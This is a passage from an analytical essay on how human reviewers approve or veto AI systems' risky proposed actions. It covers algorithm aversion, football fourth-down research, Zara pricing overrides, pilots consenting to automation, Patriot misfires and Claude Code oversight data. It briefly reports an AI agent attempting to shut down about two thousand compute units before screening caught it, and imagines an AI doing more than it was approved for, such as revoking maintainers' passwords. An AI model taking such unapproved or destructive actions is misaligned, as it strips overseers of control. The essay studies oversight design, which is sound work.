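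People also distrust an algorithm because they compare it with their goal instead of with the alternative. Chicago Booth's *Why we prefer human judgment* describes a study in which participants who had learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. An engineer makes the same mistake by asking whether the AI system is reliable enough instead of whether cutting off the servers is better than leaving them connected.

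*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) tests a further explanation, diminishing sensitivity, in nine studies with 4,820 participants. Diminishing sensitivity means that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between being exactly right and missing by one feels larger than the difference between missing by ten and missing by eleven.

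This can lead people to reject the better forecaster. Suppose, for example, that annoyance grows with the square root of the error. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Forecaster | Errors | Average error | Average annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Algorithm | Always 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Unpredictable | Person | 0 or 10, equally often | 5 | 1.6 |
| Predictable | Algorithm | Always 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
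| Predictable | Person | 0 or 5, equally often | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The algorithm has the smaller average error in both tasks, but in the unpredictable one people would choose the person, who is exactly right half the time. Dietvorst and Bharti found this pattern in their participants, who were less likely to use the best available algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict, and favoured riskier methods that often performed worse.

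These participants were seeking variance. An engineer who reasons as they did might veto the AI system's cut-off and then carry out an equally risky plan of their own. The experiments offered a choice between two ways of forecasting, so they apply more directly to a veto that hands the decision to a person than to one after which nothing happens.

One possible remedy is to let reviewers modify an action. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, were more tolerant of its errors and more likely to use it again. Similarly, an engineer asked to approve disconnecting the payment servers for an hour could choose half an hour instead. But some actions lose most of their value when changed, and a half-hour disconnection may end before anyone has found the intruder.

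### Judging each action alone

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argue that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique. This makes them too cautious, because they overlook how gains and losses offset each other over many decisions.

The standard illustration is a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a friend, with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. The friend would accept only if he could play a hundred times. The LitCharts study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives the average return from a hundred bets as $5,000 and the chance of losing any money as 1 in 2,300. For someone who counts each dollar lost as two, one bet is worth nothing, but two are worth $50, because a win on one can offset a loss on the other.

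The next table applies the same reasoning to independent cut-offs.

| Cut-offs judged together | Average total gain | Chance of an overall loss | Value if losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 42% | −$53,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | 39% | $7,000 |
| 10 | $1 million | 26% | $747,000 |
| 100 | $10 million | 2% | $9.96 million |

An engineer who counts losses double and judges each cut-off alone refuses all hundred cut-offs, giving up $10 million on average. The same engineer would approve them after adding the results together before weighing them, even with the same dislike of losses. Combining just two cut-offs is enough to make approval worthwhile.

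This argument holds even without a hundred break-ins, because the company can pool the cut-off with purchases, account freezes and every other risk it takes. The results must be largely independent, since even a weak correlation brings back much of the risk. Pooling also doesn't reduce the largest possible total loss, so a company that one bad cut-off could ruin still has good reason to refuse it.

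Kahneman and Lovallo describe a second bias that works in the opposite direction. People who treat a problem as unique also ignore past results and forecast too optimistically from their plans. An AI system's inflated forecast may go to a timid reviewer, and the two errors can partly cancel. In that case, persuading the engineer to consider a hundred cut-offs together would do harm unless the company also discounted the forecasts, because a hundred actions that each lose money on average are almost certain to lose money overall.

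### Layers of approval

An organisation can also refuse too many actions even when none of its reviewers is too cautious. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with organisations where any one of several people can approve it.

Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, and two reviewers make their mistakes independently.

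| Rule | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Either can approve | 96% | 36% | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Both must approve, but each is more lenient | 81% | 12% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

A second reviewer makes the organisation equally better at telling good proposals from bad whether it requires both approvals or only one, but requiring both raises its threshold for approval, while requiring one lowers it. For every 100 good and 100 bad proposals, requiring a second approval prevents 16 wrongful approvals and adds 16 wrongful vetoes. If 58% of proposals are good, the extra approval is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful veto. If five approvals were required, 33% of good proposals would get through.

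The last row shows how to gain from a second opinion without these extra refusals. Each reviewer in that row approves 90% of good actions and 34% of bad ones, with the same discrimination as before. Requiring both to approve lets through slightly more good actions and fewer bad ones than a reviewer working alone does. Reviewers who know someone else will also check should therefore be more lenient than they would be alone. If fear of blame makes each of them stricter instead, together they will refuse even more good actions.

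An automatic filter also counts as a layer of review, because an action must then pass both the filter and the engineer. Reviewers who read the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake, so their errors aren't independent. A second review then does less to separate good actions from bad ones, though it also adds fewer refusals.

### Football coaches on fourth down

The causes described so far explain why people might pass up good risks. To test whether they do, researchers need decisions where both options have a known value, and American football has thousands of them.

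In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards. It keeps the ball if it succeeds, but otherwise the opponents take over at that spot. The team can instead kick, either to give the opponents the ball further down the field (a punt) or to try for three points (a field goal). Going for it is usually the high-variance choice.

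Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used 732 professional football games from 1998 to 2000 to work out whether teams should kick or go for it on fourth down. He first estimated how many points it was worth to have the ball at each position on the field. Each position's value is the score it leads to plus the value of the next position, so he solved for all the values together. He valued kicks from their actual results. Teams seldom went for it on fourth down, so he valued that choice from 4,733 plays on third down.

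| Better choice, by Romer's estimates | Number of decisions | Team kicked | Team went for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 1,604 | 1,595 | 9 |
| Go for it | 1,068 | 959 | 109 |

The clearest case is a team two yards from scoring a touchdown, which is worth about seven points. A field goal is almost certain to earn three points, and a touchdown attempt succeeds about three times in seven, so both choices immediately earn about three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponents with the ball in a very poor position. Romer estimated that attempting the touchdown was better if it succeeded more than 18% of the time, and the actual rate was about 45%. The attempt raised the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, a lot for a single play, but the teams in his sample kicked a field goal all nine times.

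Romer tested several possible justifications for the coaches' choices. He estimated that seven early points raised the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as three did, slightly more than in proportion, so wanting to win was not a reason to favour three sure points over a chance of seven. He found no sign that a failed attempt hurt a team's later play. Coaches also know things that the averages leave out, such as the weather and the strength of the opposing defence. If they had used this knowledge to pick only the best moments, their rare attempts would have done better than average. Across 1,338 attempts from whole games, the results almost exactly matched his predictions from third down.

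Loss aversion would have to be strong to explain the refusals. In one common position, a punt left a team with about a 51% chance of winning. Going for it raised that chance to 57% if it succeeded, which happened 64% of the time, and lowered it to 47% if it failed. Coaches kicked about half the time, and Romer calculated that a coach would have to weigh falls in the chance of winning roughly three times as heavily as rises to be indifferent between kicking and going for it.

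The coaches consistently passed up good risks, but the total effect on a season was small. Romer estimated that going for it on fourth down whenever that was the better choice would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points per game, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

### Later challenges and a change in behaviour

Later researchers mostly agree with Romer about the direction of the error but are less sure of its size. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), a review, reports a near-universal consensus that coaches had been too conservative. It also cites Michael Lopez's caution that the data record the distance a team needs only approximately. A coach can see whether "one yard" means a few inches or much more, so some refusals that look wrong in the data may have been right.

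Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) point out in *Analytics, have some humility* that models estimating the chance of winning learn from hundreds of thousands of plays, but all the plays in a game share one result, and the data included only 4,101 games with a winner. To measure the resulting uncertainty, they resampled the games at random, refitted the model 101 times and counted how often it recommended the same choice.

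In one example, a football analyst had called going for it on fourth down a strong choice that added 3.6 percentage points to the chance of winning. Brill and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.1 points, with a plausible range from −4 to 5, and kicking came out ahead in 44% of their refitted models. Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, they were confident of the right choice in only 48%.

Even in those clear cases, the coaches made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% when they should have gone for it. Brill and colleagues' method understates the uncertainty, because every refitted model shares the same simplifications. But uncertainty alone would produce errors in both directions, and the coaches' errors were mostly refusals.

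Romer suggested that coaches' later behaviour could show why they refused. If they disliked risking a lead or a close game, they would keep kicking, but if they had misjudged the odds, better data and analysis would change their decisions. For years their decisions changed very little. Yam and Lopez (2019), in *What was lost?*, knew of no evidence that coaches had changed their decisions after Romer's paper. Fox Sports counted 463 fourth-down attempts in 1994, 456 in 2004 and 451 in 2014.

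Fourth-down attempts then rose quickly. In 2017, teams that needed one yard went for it less than half the time, but early in the 2020 season they did so 69% of the time, according to ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020). Teams made 766 attempts in 2024, about 60% more per game than a decade earlier, and the share that succeeded rose from 46% to 57%. With a week of the 2025 season left, they had made a record 837, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. Statistical analysis contributed to this change, but punts also became rarer because new rules improved teams' starting positions and made long field goals easier.

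The change favours Romer's second explanation, but fear of blame could also account for it. Romer noted that coaches have a reason to follow standard practice if departing from it hurts them more when they fail than it helps them when they succeed. Once enough coaches go for it on fourth down, a failed attempt is no longer unusual and harms the coach less. It can still hurt, though. Fox Sports' *4th down tries on a record-setting pace early in NFL season* describes how the Minnesota Vikings passed up an easy kick for a choice that raised their chance of winning by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, failed, and lost the game.

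A low number of fourth-down attempts is also weak evidence that a football team is too cautious. According to PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, the Seattle Seahawks have the fewest attempts since 2021, yet their decisions agree with PFF's model. Likewise, a company can't tell from an engineer's refusal rate alone whether the engineer's threshold for approving actions is too high.

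### Managers who override algorithms

Shop managers who can override a computer's recommendations are more like reviewers than coaches are, because they decide whether to accept a proposal instead of choosing between plays. However, their decisions are usually routine and seldom urgent.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied the fashion chain Zara, which used an algorithm to recommend prices during clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then let its country managers decide whether to follow the recommendations. It expected that they would, because their bonuses depended on revenue. The table shows what they did in the winter sale of 2010.

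| Managers | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where Zara owned the shops | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

After Zara introduced the algorithm, managers kept cutting prices when stock seemed unlikely to sell out in time, as they had before. For each extra week the stock would take to sell, they were about one percentage point more likely to override the algorithm's recommendation. They could see unsold clothes, but had to calculate the revenue lost by selling them too cheaply.

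Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute managers' overrides of Zara's pricing system to attachment to the old method and to how prominently the screen displayed stock figures. Loss aversion could produce a similar pattern if managers treated leftover stock as a loss, but the study didn't test this. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own shops overrode the system more often, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less.

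Zara first changed the screen to show the revenue each manager had earned relative to the initial value of the stock, which had no clear effect. A year later it added the manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own shops. The rate rose by 15 points among those who had followed the recommendations least and fell by 5 among those who had followed them most. Some of that convergence could be chance, since unusually low and high figures both tend to move back towards the average.

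This result suggests that showing an expected value of $100,000 on an approval screen may have little effect unless the engineer has something to compare it with. The result is weaker evidence about money lost through overrides. Revenue improved as managers followed the system more, but every country got the new screens at the same time, and the 5.8% gain came from a small pilot of the whole system, not from a comparison of individual overrides.

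Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* gives more direct evidence. The experiment took place at a seller of replacement car parts whose staff could override a data-driven tool. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list it among those that linked overrides to worse outcomes.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could override the test's recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who did so more often made worse hires on average, judged by how long the workers stayed. An override could mean hiring someone the test rated poorly or rejecting someone it rated highly, so the result concerns bad overrides in general, not excessive caution.

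Research funding involves high variance because a novel project may fail completely or open up a new field. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals at a university and collected 2,130 evaluations. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. This fits a reluctance to back uncertain ideas, but novelty isn't the same as variance, and the scores can't show whether the novel proposals were worth more on average.

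### When the override was right

Human overrides can be valuable when the algorithm lacks information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's review includes studies in which people improved results by adding what they knew. In one, only small changes helped, and in another, only large ones did. Other researchers found that employees were overriding their algorithm because it ignored some costs, and the algorithm improved once its designers understood why.

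Some refusals also prevent absurd results. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing programs that automatically followed competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and others that priced thousands of products at a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. A reviewer with a veto and a few seconds to check the prices would probably have stopped both.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes how managers at a large retailer overrode forecasts. Their overrides improved the forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were highly uncertain. The overrides made the forecasts worse when managers were responding to pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy.

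High-variance actions typically involve scarce data and high uncertainty. The evidence against overriding an algorithm comes mainly from repeated decisions, such as pricing and hiring, where the algorithm has learned from thousands of similar cases. A company may have seen very few break-ins like this one, so the engineer's knowledge that a supplier is doing maintenance tonight could be more useful than all of the AI system's training data. If so, a veto based on that knowledge would not be a conservative error.

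### Refusals of AI agents' proposals

These studies show that even experienced, well-paid people sometimes consistently pass up gains. They don't show how often reviewers refuse an AI agent's high-variance actions, because coaches, shop managers and evaluators of research face different choices. The approval data described earlier don't show this either, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers gave up nothing by refusing, and the overall rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts doesn't distinguish actions with large gains from those with trivial ones.

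A company can test why its own reviewers refuse good proposals by giving them old ones whose discounted gains are clearly above zero. It would change one feature of the review at a time and give similar groups of engineers the same evidence. If engineers approve more proposals when they judge twenty together, they had probably been judging each one alone. If they approve more when told a colleague made the proposals, algorithm aversion is the likelier cause. If they approve more when nobody will learn who decided, they had probably been afraid of blame. To test for omission bias, the company could have one group press a button to approve and another press one to refuse.

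Loss aversion is harder to isolate because it can contribute to the other causes. The company could compare approvals of two actions with the same average value but very different spreads, such as the server purchase and the payment cut-off. Engineers who care only about the average should approve both. If they approve the purchase but refuse the cut-off, loss aversion could be the reason, but they might also doubt the AI system's estimate for the cut-off. To check for that doubt, the company needs engineers to record their own estimates before they decide.

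## Delay, interruption and what happens at the deadline

If the company delays the payment cut-off, the cut-off will be less useful, but the engineer will have time to gather information that may improve the decision. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the engineer can learn, how fast the situation is getting worse and whether anyone could reverse a mistake.

### The price of a better decision

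In the running example, the hurried engineer's review gives an average value of $125,300 per case and the careful engineer's gives $196,700. If taking fifteen minutes instead of three would make the hurried engineer's review as good as the careful engineer's, the extra time would be worth about $71,000 per case, and the company should wait if the delay costs less than that. Even perfect information would raise the value only to $253,000, so a delay that costs more than about $128,000 can't be worthwhile.

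The $71,000 limit applies to costs that the company bears whatever the engineer decides, such as the extra wait for other requests in the queue. If the delay instead makes the cut-off worth a fixed amount less, the company can tolerate a loss of up to about $133,000, because it bears that loss only when the engineer approves.

A delay also helps only if the needed information arrives during it. If the log that would locate the intruder is on a machine nobody can reach, fifteen minutes of review are no more useful than three. For some decisions, such as buying extra servers, there is so little to learn that almost any delay does more harm than good.

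### Spreading harm and irreversible actions

The intruder keeps working while the engineer reads. Suppose that in each minute after the third, there is some chance that the intruder gets the card data, which would make the cut-off useless.

| Chance per minute that the cut-off becomes worthless | Average value of deciding after fifteen minutes |
|---|---|
| 0% | $197,000 |
| 1% | $174,000 |
| 3% | $136,000 |
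| 5% | $106,000 |
| 10% | $56,000 |

Deciding after three minutes is worth $125,000, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of the cut-off becoming worthless is below about 3.7% per minute. This limit is on the high side because it assumes that harmful cut-offs become worthless as often as helpful ones. A cut-off is helpful when an intruder is close to the servers, so delay is most likely to ruin the cut-offs that the engineer would most want to approve. If only helpful cut-offs lose their value, the limit falls to about 3.1%.

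The company has reason to wait longer before an action that can't be undone. If the engineer can undo an action, the company can act first and check afterwards. In the next table, the AI system disconnects the servers at once, and the engineer then takes fifteen minutes to decide whether to reconnect them. The cost of undoing the disconnection includes the sales lost while the servers are offline.

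| Cost of undoing the cut-off | Value of acting first, then checking | Extra value of checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $197,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $179,000 | $18,000 |
| $100,000 | $163,000 | $34,000 |
| $200,000 | $139,000 | $58,000 |
| Nobody can undo it | $100,000 | $97,000 |

The last column shows the largest loss from delay that the company should accept to check before acting. If undoing the cut-off costs $100,000, for example, a delay that costs $50,000 is a mistake, and the company should disconnect the servers first and investigate afterwards. If nobody can undo the cut-off, the same delay is well worth the $50,000.

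Refusals can be irreversible too. An engineer may consider a veto cautious because it leaves the option of approving later, but a later approval achieves nothing if the intruder copies the card data in the next ten minutes.

### When the reviewer doesn't answer

If the deadline passes without an answer, an organisation can treat the silence as a refusal or an approval, pass the request to someone else, or take a reversible step that keeps both options open.

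Suppose first that missing the deadline is unrelated to the quality of the proposal, for example because the engineer's phone has lost its signal. The unanswered proposals are then a fair sample of all proposals, so they should be approved if their expected value is positive and refused if it is negative. For example, cut-offs that gain $100,000 on average should go ahead.

Difficult requests probably run out of time more often than easy ones. In the drift diffusion model, decisions take longest when the evidence is weak. If the slow cases are close calls, their average value is near zero, so the timeout rule makes little difference. The rule matters more if the worst actions take longest to check, perhaps because what makes them dangerous lies several steps back in the logs.

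The next table compares the four rules when 10% of helpful cut-offs and 40% of harmful ones time out. The figures are averages per unanswered case, before subtracting losses from the extra time or the holding step.

| What happens after a timeout | Timeouts unrelated to quality | Harmful cut-offs time out four times as often |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses | $0 | $0 |
| The company approves | $100,000 | −$159,000 |
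| A hurried colleague decides | $125,000 | −$63,000 |
| A holding step allows a careful check | $197,000 | $45,000 |

Approving unanswered requests no longer makes money on average once requests for harmful cut-offs time out about 1.65 times as often as requests for helpful ones. The colleague in the third row does worse than automatic refusal would. This is because the calculation assumes the colleague still expects cut-offs to gain $100,000 on average, and three minutes of evidence isn't enough to correct that belief. Telling the colleague the results of earlier timed-out cases would help.

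The company can find out which column it is in by having someone examine a sample of unanswered proposals later, without a deadline. It shouldn't use the average for all proposals, because that may have the opposite sign from the average for unanswered ones.

An intruder who knows the timeout rule and wants its default outcome can also send the engineer so many alerts that the deadline passes without an answer. The servers then go offline if silence means approval, or stay connected if it means refusal.

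A holding step avoids much of this problem, but only if it is predictable and easy to undo. For example, the company might block the payment servers from sending data to unfamiliar addresses while they keep taking payments. In the second column of the table, holding beats refusing as long as it costs less than $45,000 per case. The hold also needs its own deadline and someone responsible for ending it, or a temporary block can last for weeks.

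### Pilots who consented to the wrong thing

Aviation researchers use "management by consent" for automation that needs a person's approval before it acts, and "management by exception" for automation that acts unless a person intervenes. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested management by consent in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, which the aircraft's automated systems would carry out if the pilot agreed. Every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

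Olson and Sarter (1999) define two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, as with an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects or carries out the instruction in an unwanted way.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Requiring their approval didn't prevent these mistakes, because they could agree to an instruction without knowing how the computer would carry it out. An engineer could make the same mistake by approving "disconnect the payment servers" without knowing that the AI system also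 plans to cancel the passwords of everyone who maintains them.

General suspicion of the automation doesn't seem to help. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in the automation made detection worse, as did high trust in air traffic control.

Missing a conflict in an instruction can also slow the response once its effects appear. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a simulator study in which some pilots had a system that automatically loaded instructions into the flight computer. These pilots were less likely to notice when an instruction told them to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some wasted time looking for a fault in the autopilot.

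Olson describes the fatal 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted an unexpected change of approach and were short of time. They entered "R" into the flight computer to select a point called Rozo, but the computer selected a radio beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft began to turn around while descending among mountains, and the crew took almost a minute to realise that it was off course.

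In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents preferred approval in advance, and most of those who explained this preference said that it kept them in control. They leaned more towards intervention by exception when time pressure was high, the workload was heavy or the task was less critical. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

The shift is understandable, since a busy pilot has no time to approve everything. But intervention by exception depends on noticing problems, and the pilots in the experiment were worst at that under time pressure. The experiment tested only approval in advance, so it can't show which arrangement would have caught more conflicts.

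### Intervening too early or too late

A study of air traffic controllers shows that intervening only by exception can be hard even without a strict deadline. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods examined a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the system's rules and a series of imagined incidents to resolve together.

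In one incident, an aircraft loses its radio just after reporting that it has begun to climb. Nobody knows its altitude or where it will go, and rush-hour traffic is approaching. One controller proposed taking command of all the incoming aircraft at once, but others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would overload the controllers. Directing only the leading aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed together. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't have all the parameters.

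Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who acts early has little evidence and has to restrict many aircraft, because it isn't yet clear which ones are in danger. Waiting provides better evidence, but the controller must then take over as the situation worsens, with time to direct only a few aircraft. The possible interventions therefore change while the controller is deciding whether to intervene. In the payment cut-off, too, a brief block on one server may no longer be enough if the engineer waits, and disconnecting everything may be the only option left.

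The study involved a few people looking at static pictures of a radar screen, so it is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how often controllers get it wrong. Dekker and Woods found the same pattern in their other incidents, which included storms and a loss of cabin pressure.

They also explain why experience may not solve the problem. After intervening late, controllers feel they had a narrow escape and start to intervene earlier. But an early intervention prevents the predicted trouble, so they can't tell whether it would have happened. They may then drift back to intervening late, until the next close call. An engineer who disconnects servers at the first sign of an intruder would have the same difficulty learning whether the disconnection was necessary.

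An alarm that goes off at a fixed level doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone still has to set the level, and the alarm will usually go off too early or too late. Dekker and Woods recommend that the automated system instead report continuously how hard it is working to keep things under control, so that the person can ask questions before a crisis. For example, the AI system could tell the engineer an hour earlier that it was tracking an intruder and might need to disconnect the payment servers. The engineer could then read the logs before the three minutes began.

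### Patriot missiles and fighter aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. US units made only 11 Patriot engagements in total, and the other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles.

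The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, describes the system's operating procedure as "largely automatic" and notes that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Its public summary doesn't include how long the crews had to decide, but it explains that heavy missile attacks would call for such a design. An incoming missile may hit its target if no one fires at it, so waiting for a person to deliberate could be disastrous.

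Only nine ballistic missiles arrived over 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The two mistaken engagements amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but 18% of all engagements. If 1,000 missiles had arrived, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. A rule that favours firing when the crew doesn't object may therefore be right in one war and badly wrong in the next, even if the equipment classifies objects just as accurately.

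Hawley describes the crews' role as supervising automatic control systems. Their training relied on drills, and the organisation's culture stressed reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question", so they had little preparation for overruling it. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training didn't cover this. Hawley therefore places much of the responsibility on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

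More time alone might not have saved the aircraft. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and a Patriot battery could be nearly isolated from other sources of information, so a crew that waited might have learned little about what it was looking at. The Board recommended more operator control, along with repairs to the identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

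Acting on silence makes more sense for the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters. The system waits until the aircraft is within seconds of hitting the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up unless the pilot overrides it. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness during hard turns. Failing to pull up when needed means a crash, while a needless pull-up usually does little harm. A pilot who doesn't react this close to the ground is also likely to be unconscious or disoriented, so silence is a reason to act. In the Patriot cases, the crew's silence was not similar evidence that firing was right.

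### Interrupting AI agents

As people gain experience with AI agents, they often stop approving each action in advance and instead intervene only when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

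Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, which wouldn't count as an interruption. Switching to automatic approval would therefore raise the interruption rate even if the person were no more watchful. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

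The reasons for interrupting suggest that few interruptions were vetoes of dangerous actions. In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, interrupted an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had already received enough help in 7%. A company therefore can't use interruption rates to measure how many harmful actions its reviewers catch.

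Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The time available to interrupt an agent varies widely. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. The agent may finish a short turn before the user has understood what it is doing, and the user may have stopped watching during a long one.

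The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 11% of its stops, the purpose was to get approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses give the person time without requiring them to notice a problem first. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

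Another way to gain time is to make the decision earlier. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which the user can review, edit and approve a whole plan before the agent starts, and can still intervene later. Similarly, the engineer could authorize the AI system in advance to disconnect the payment servers if it finds specific signs of an intruder there. The engineer would then need to decide within three minutes only when the evidence didn't match those signs.

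### Smaller first steps

An organisation can often learn from a small version of an action before committing itself. Suppose a retailer's AI system proposes a price change with the same average value ($100,000) and spread ($500,000) as the cut-off. The retailer tries it in a tenth of its shops, and the results are as informative as the careful engineer's check. The trial is worth $10,000 on average, and using its results to decide about the other shops is worth about $177,000. The total is $187,000, compared with $125,000 from a hurried decision about all the shops. The trial also limits a bad price to a tenth of the damage before the retailer can withdraw it.

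This works because the gains and losses grow with the number of shops. But if the intruder could take the same data from any payment server, disconnecting a tenth of them would lose the company a tenth of its sales and might provide almost no protection. A trial also has to produce results quickly enough, and the first shops have to resemble the rest.

Operations that repeat the same command many times are easier to divide. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes on about two thousand units of the company's computing system and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. The company's automatic screening caught the commands. If such a command ran on one unit first, a reviewer could see its effect before it reached the rest.

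### Undoing and repairing damage

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, for example by restoring deleted files from a copy. It makes an action easier to undo and so reduces the value of waiting. But someone first has to notice the harm, and a backup is of little use if the company deletes it after 30 days and discovers the damage after 40.

When rollback isn't enough, people or agents have to repair the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs an update from a software maker's official server without detecting that attackers have taken over the server. The update adds the computer to a network that attacks other computers. The agent could disconnect the computer, remove the update, restore the whole system from a backup, or erase everything and replace all the passwords. The more thorough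 options take longer, and the computer may go on attacking others in the meantime.

Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans. People tended to prefer plans that were fast and narrowly aimed at the problem, even when those plans were less thorough or did less to prevent future problems. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Two engineers on different shifts might therefore choose very different repairs, so a company should settle its priorities before an incident.

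The researchers then trained a program to predict these preferences and used it to choose among an agent's recovery plans in 50 test scenarios, which included exposed personal data and malicious programs. Human judges rated the results 120 Elo points above those of the basic agent, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The method assumes that something else has already detected the harm, so the results don't show how well agents would recover from mistakes that nobody had noticed.

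Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. In Anthropic's February data, Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions taken through the company's API as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million. Claude also judged each action separately, which can hide harm that builds up over several steps.

Restoring the system also doesn't bring back customers who bought elsewhere in the meantime. If the engineer refuses the cut-off and the intruder copies the card data, the company can replace the cards and compensate their owners, but the thief will still have the names and addresses. Before relying on recovery, a reviewer should therefore ask what would still be lost after a successful repair, and include that loss in the value of the action or of the refusal.

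## Responsibility for the decision and ways to check reviewers

If the engineer approves the payment cut-off and it goes wrong, or vetoes it and the intruder gets the card data, people will ask who was responsible. That depends partly on what the engineer could find out and do in three minutes.

### What a three-minute reviewer can answer for

Sterz and colleagues list causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions as the four conditions for effective oversight. They argue that the first three make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk, and that a responsible person with fitting intentions is an effective overseer. Any of the four conditions can be missing when a review is short.

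Causal power means that the person's choice can change the system or its effects. The engineer lacks it if the command to disconnect the servers takes ten minutes to work, or if the veto option appears on the screen for only a split second.

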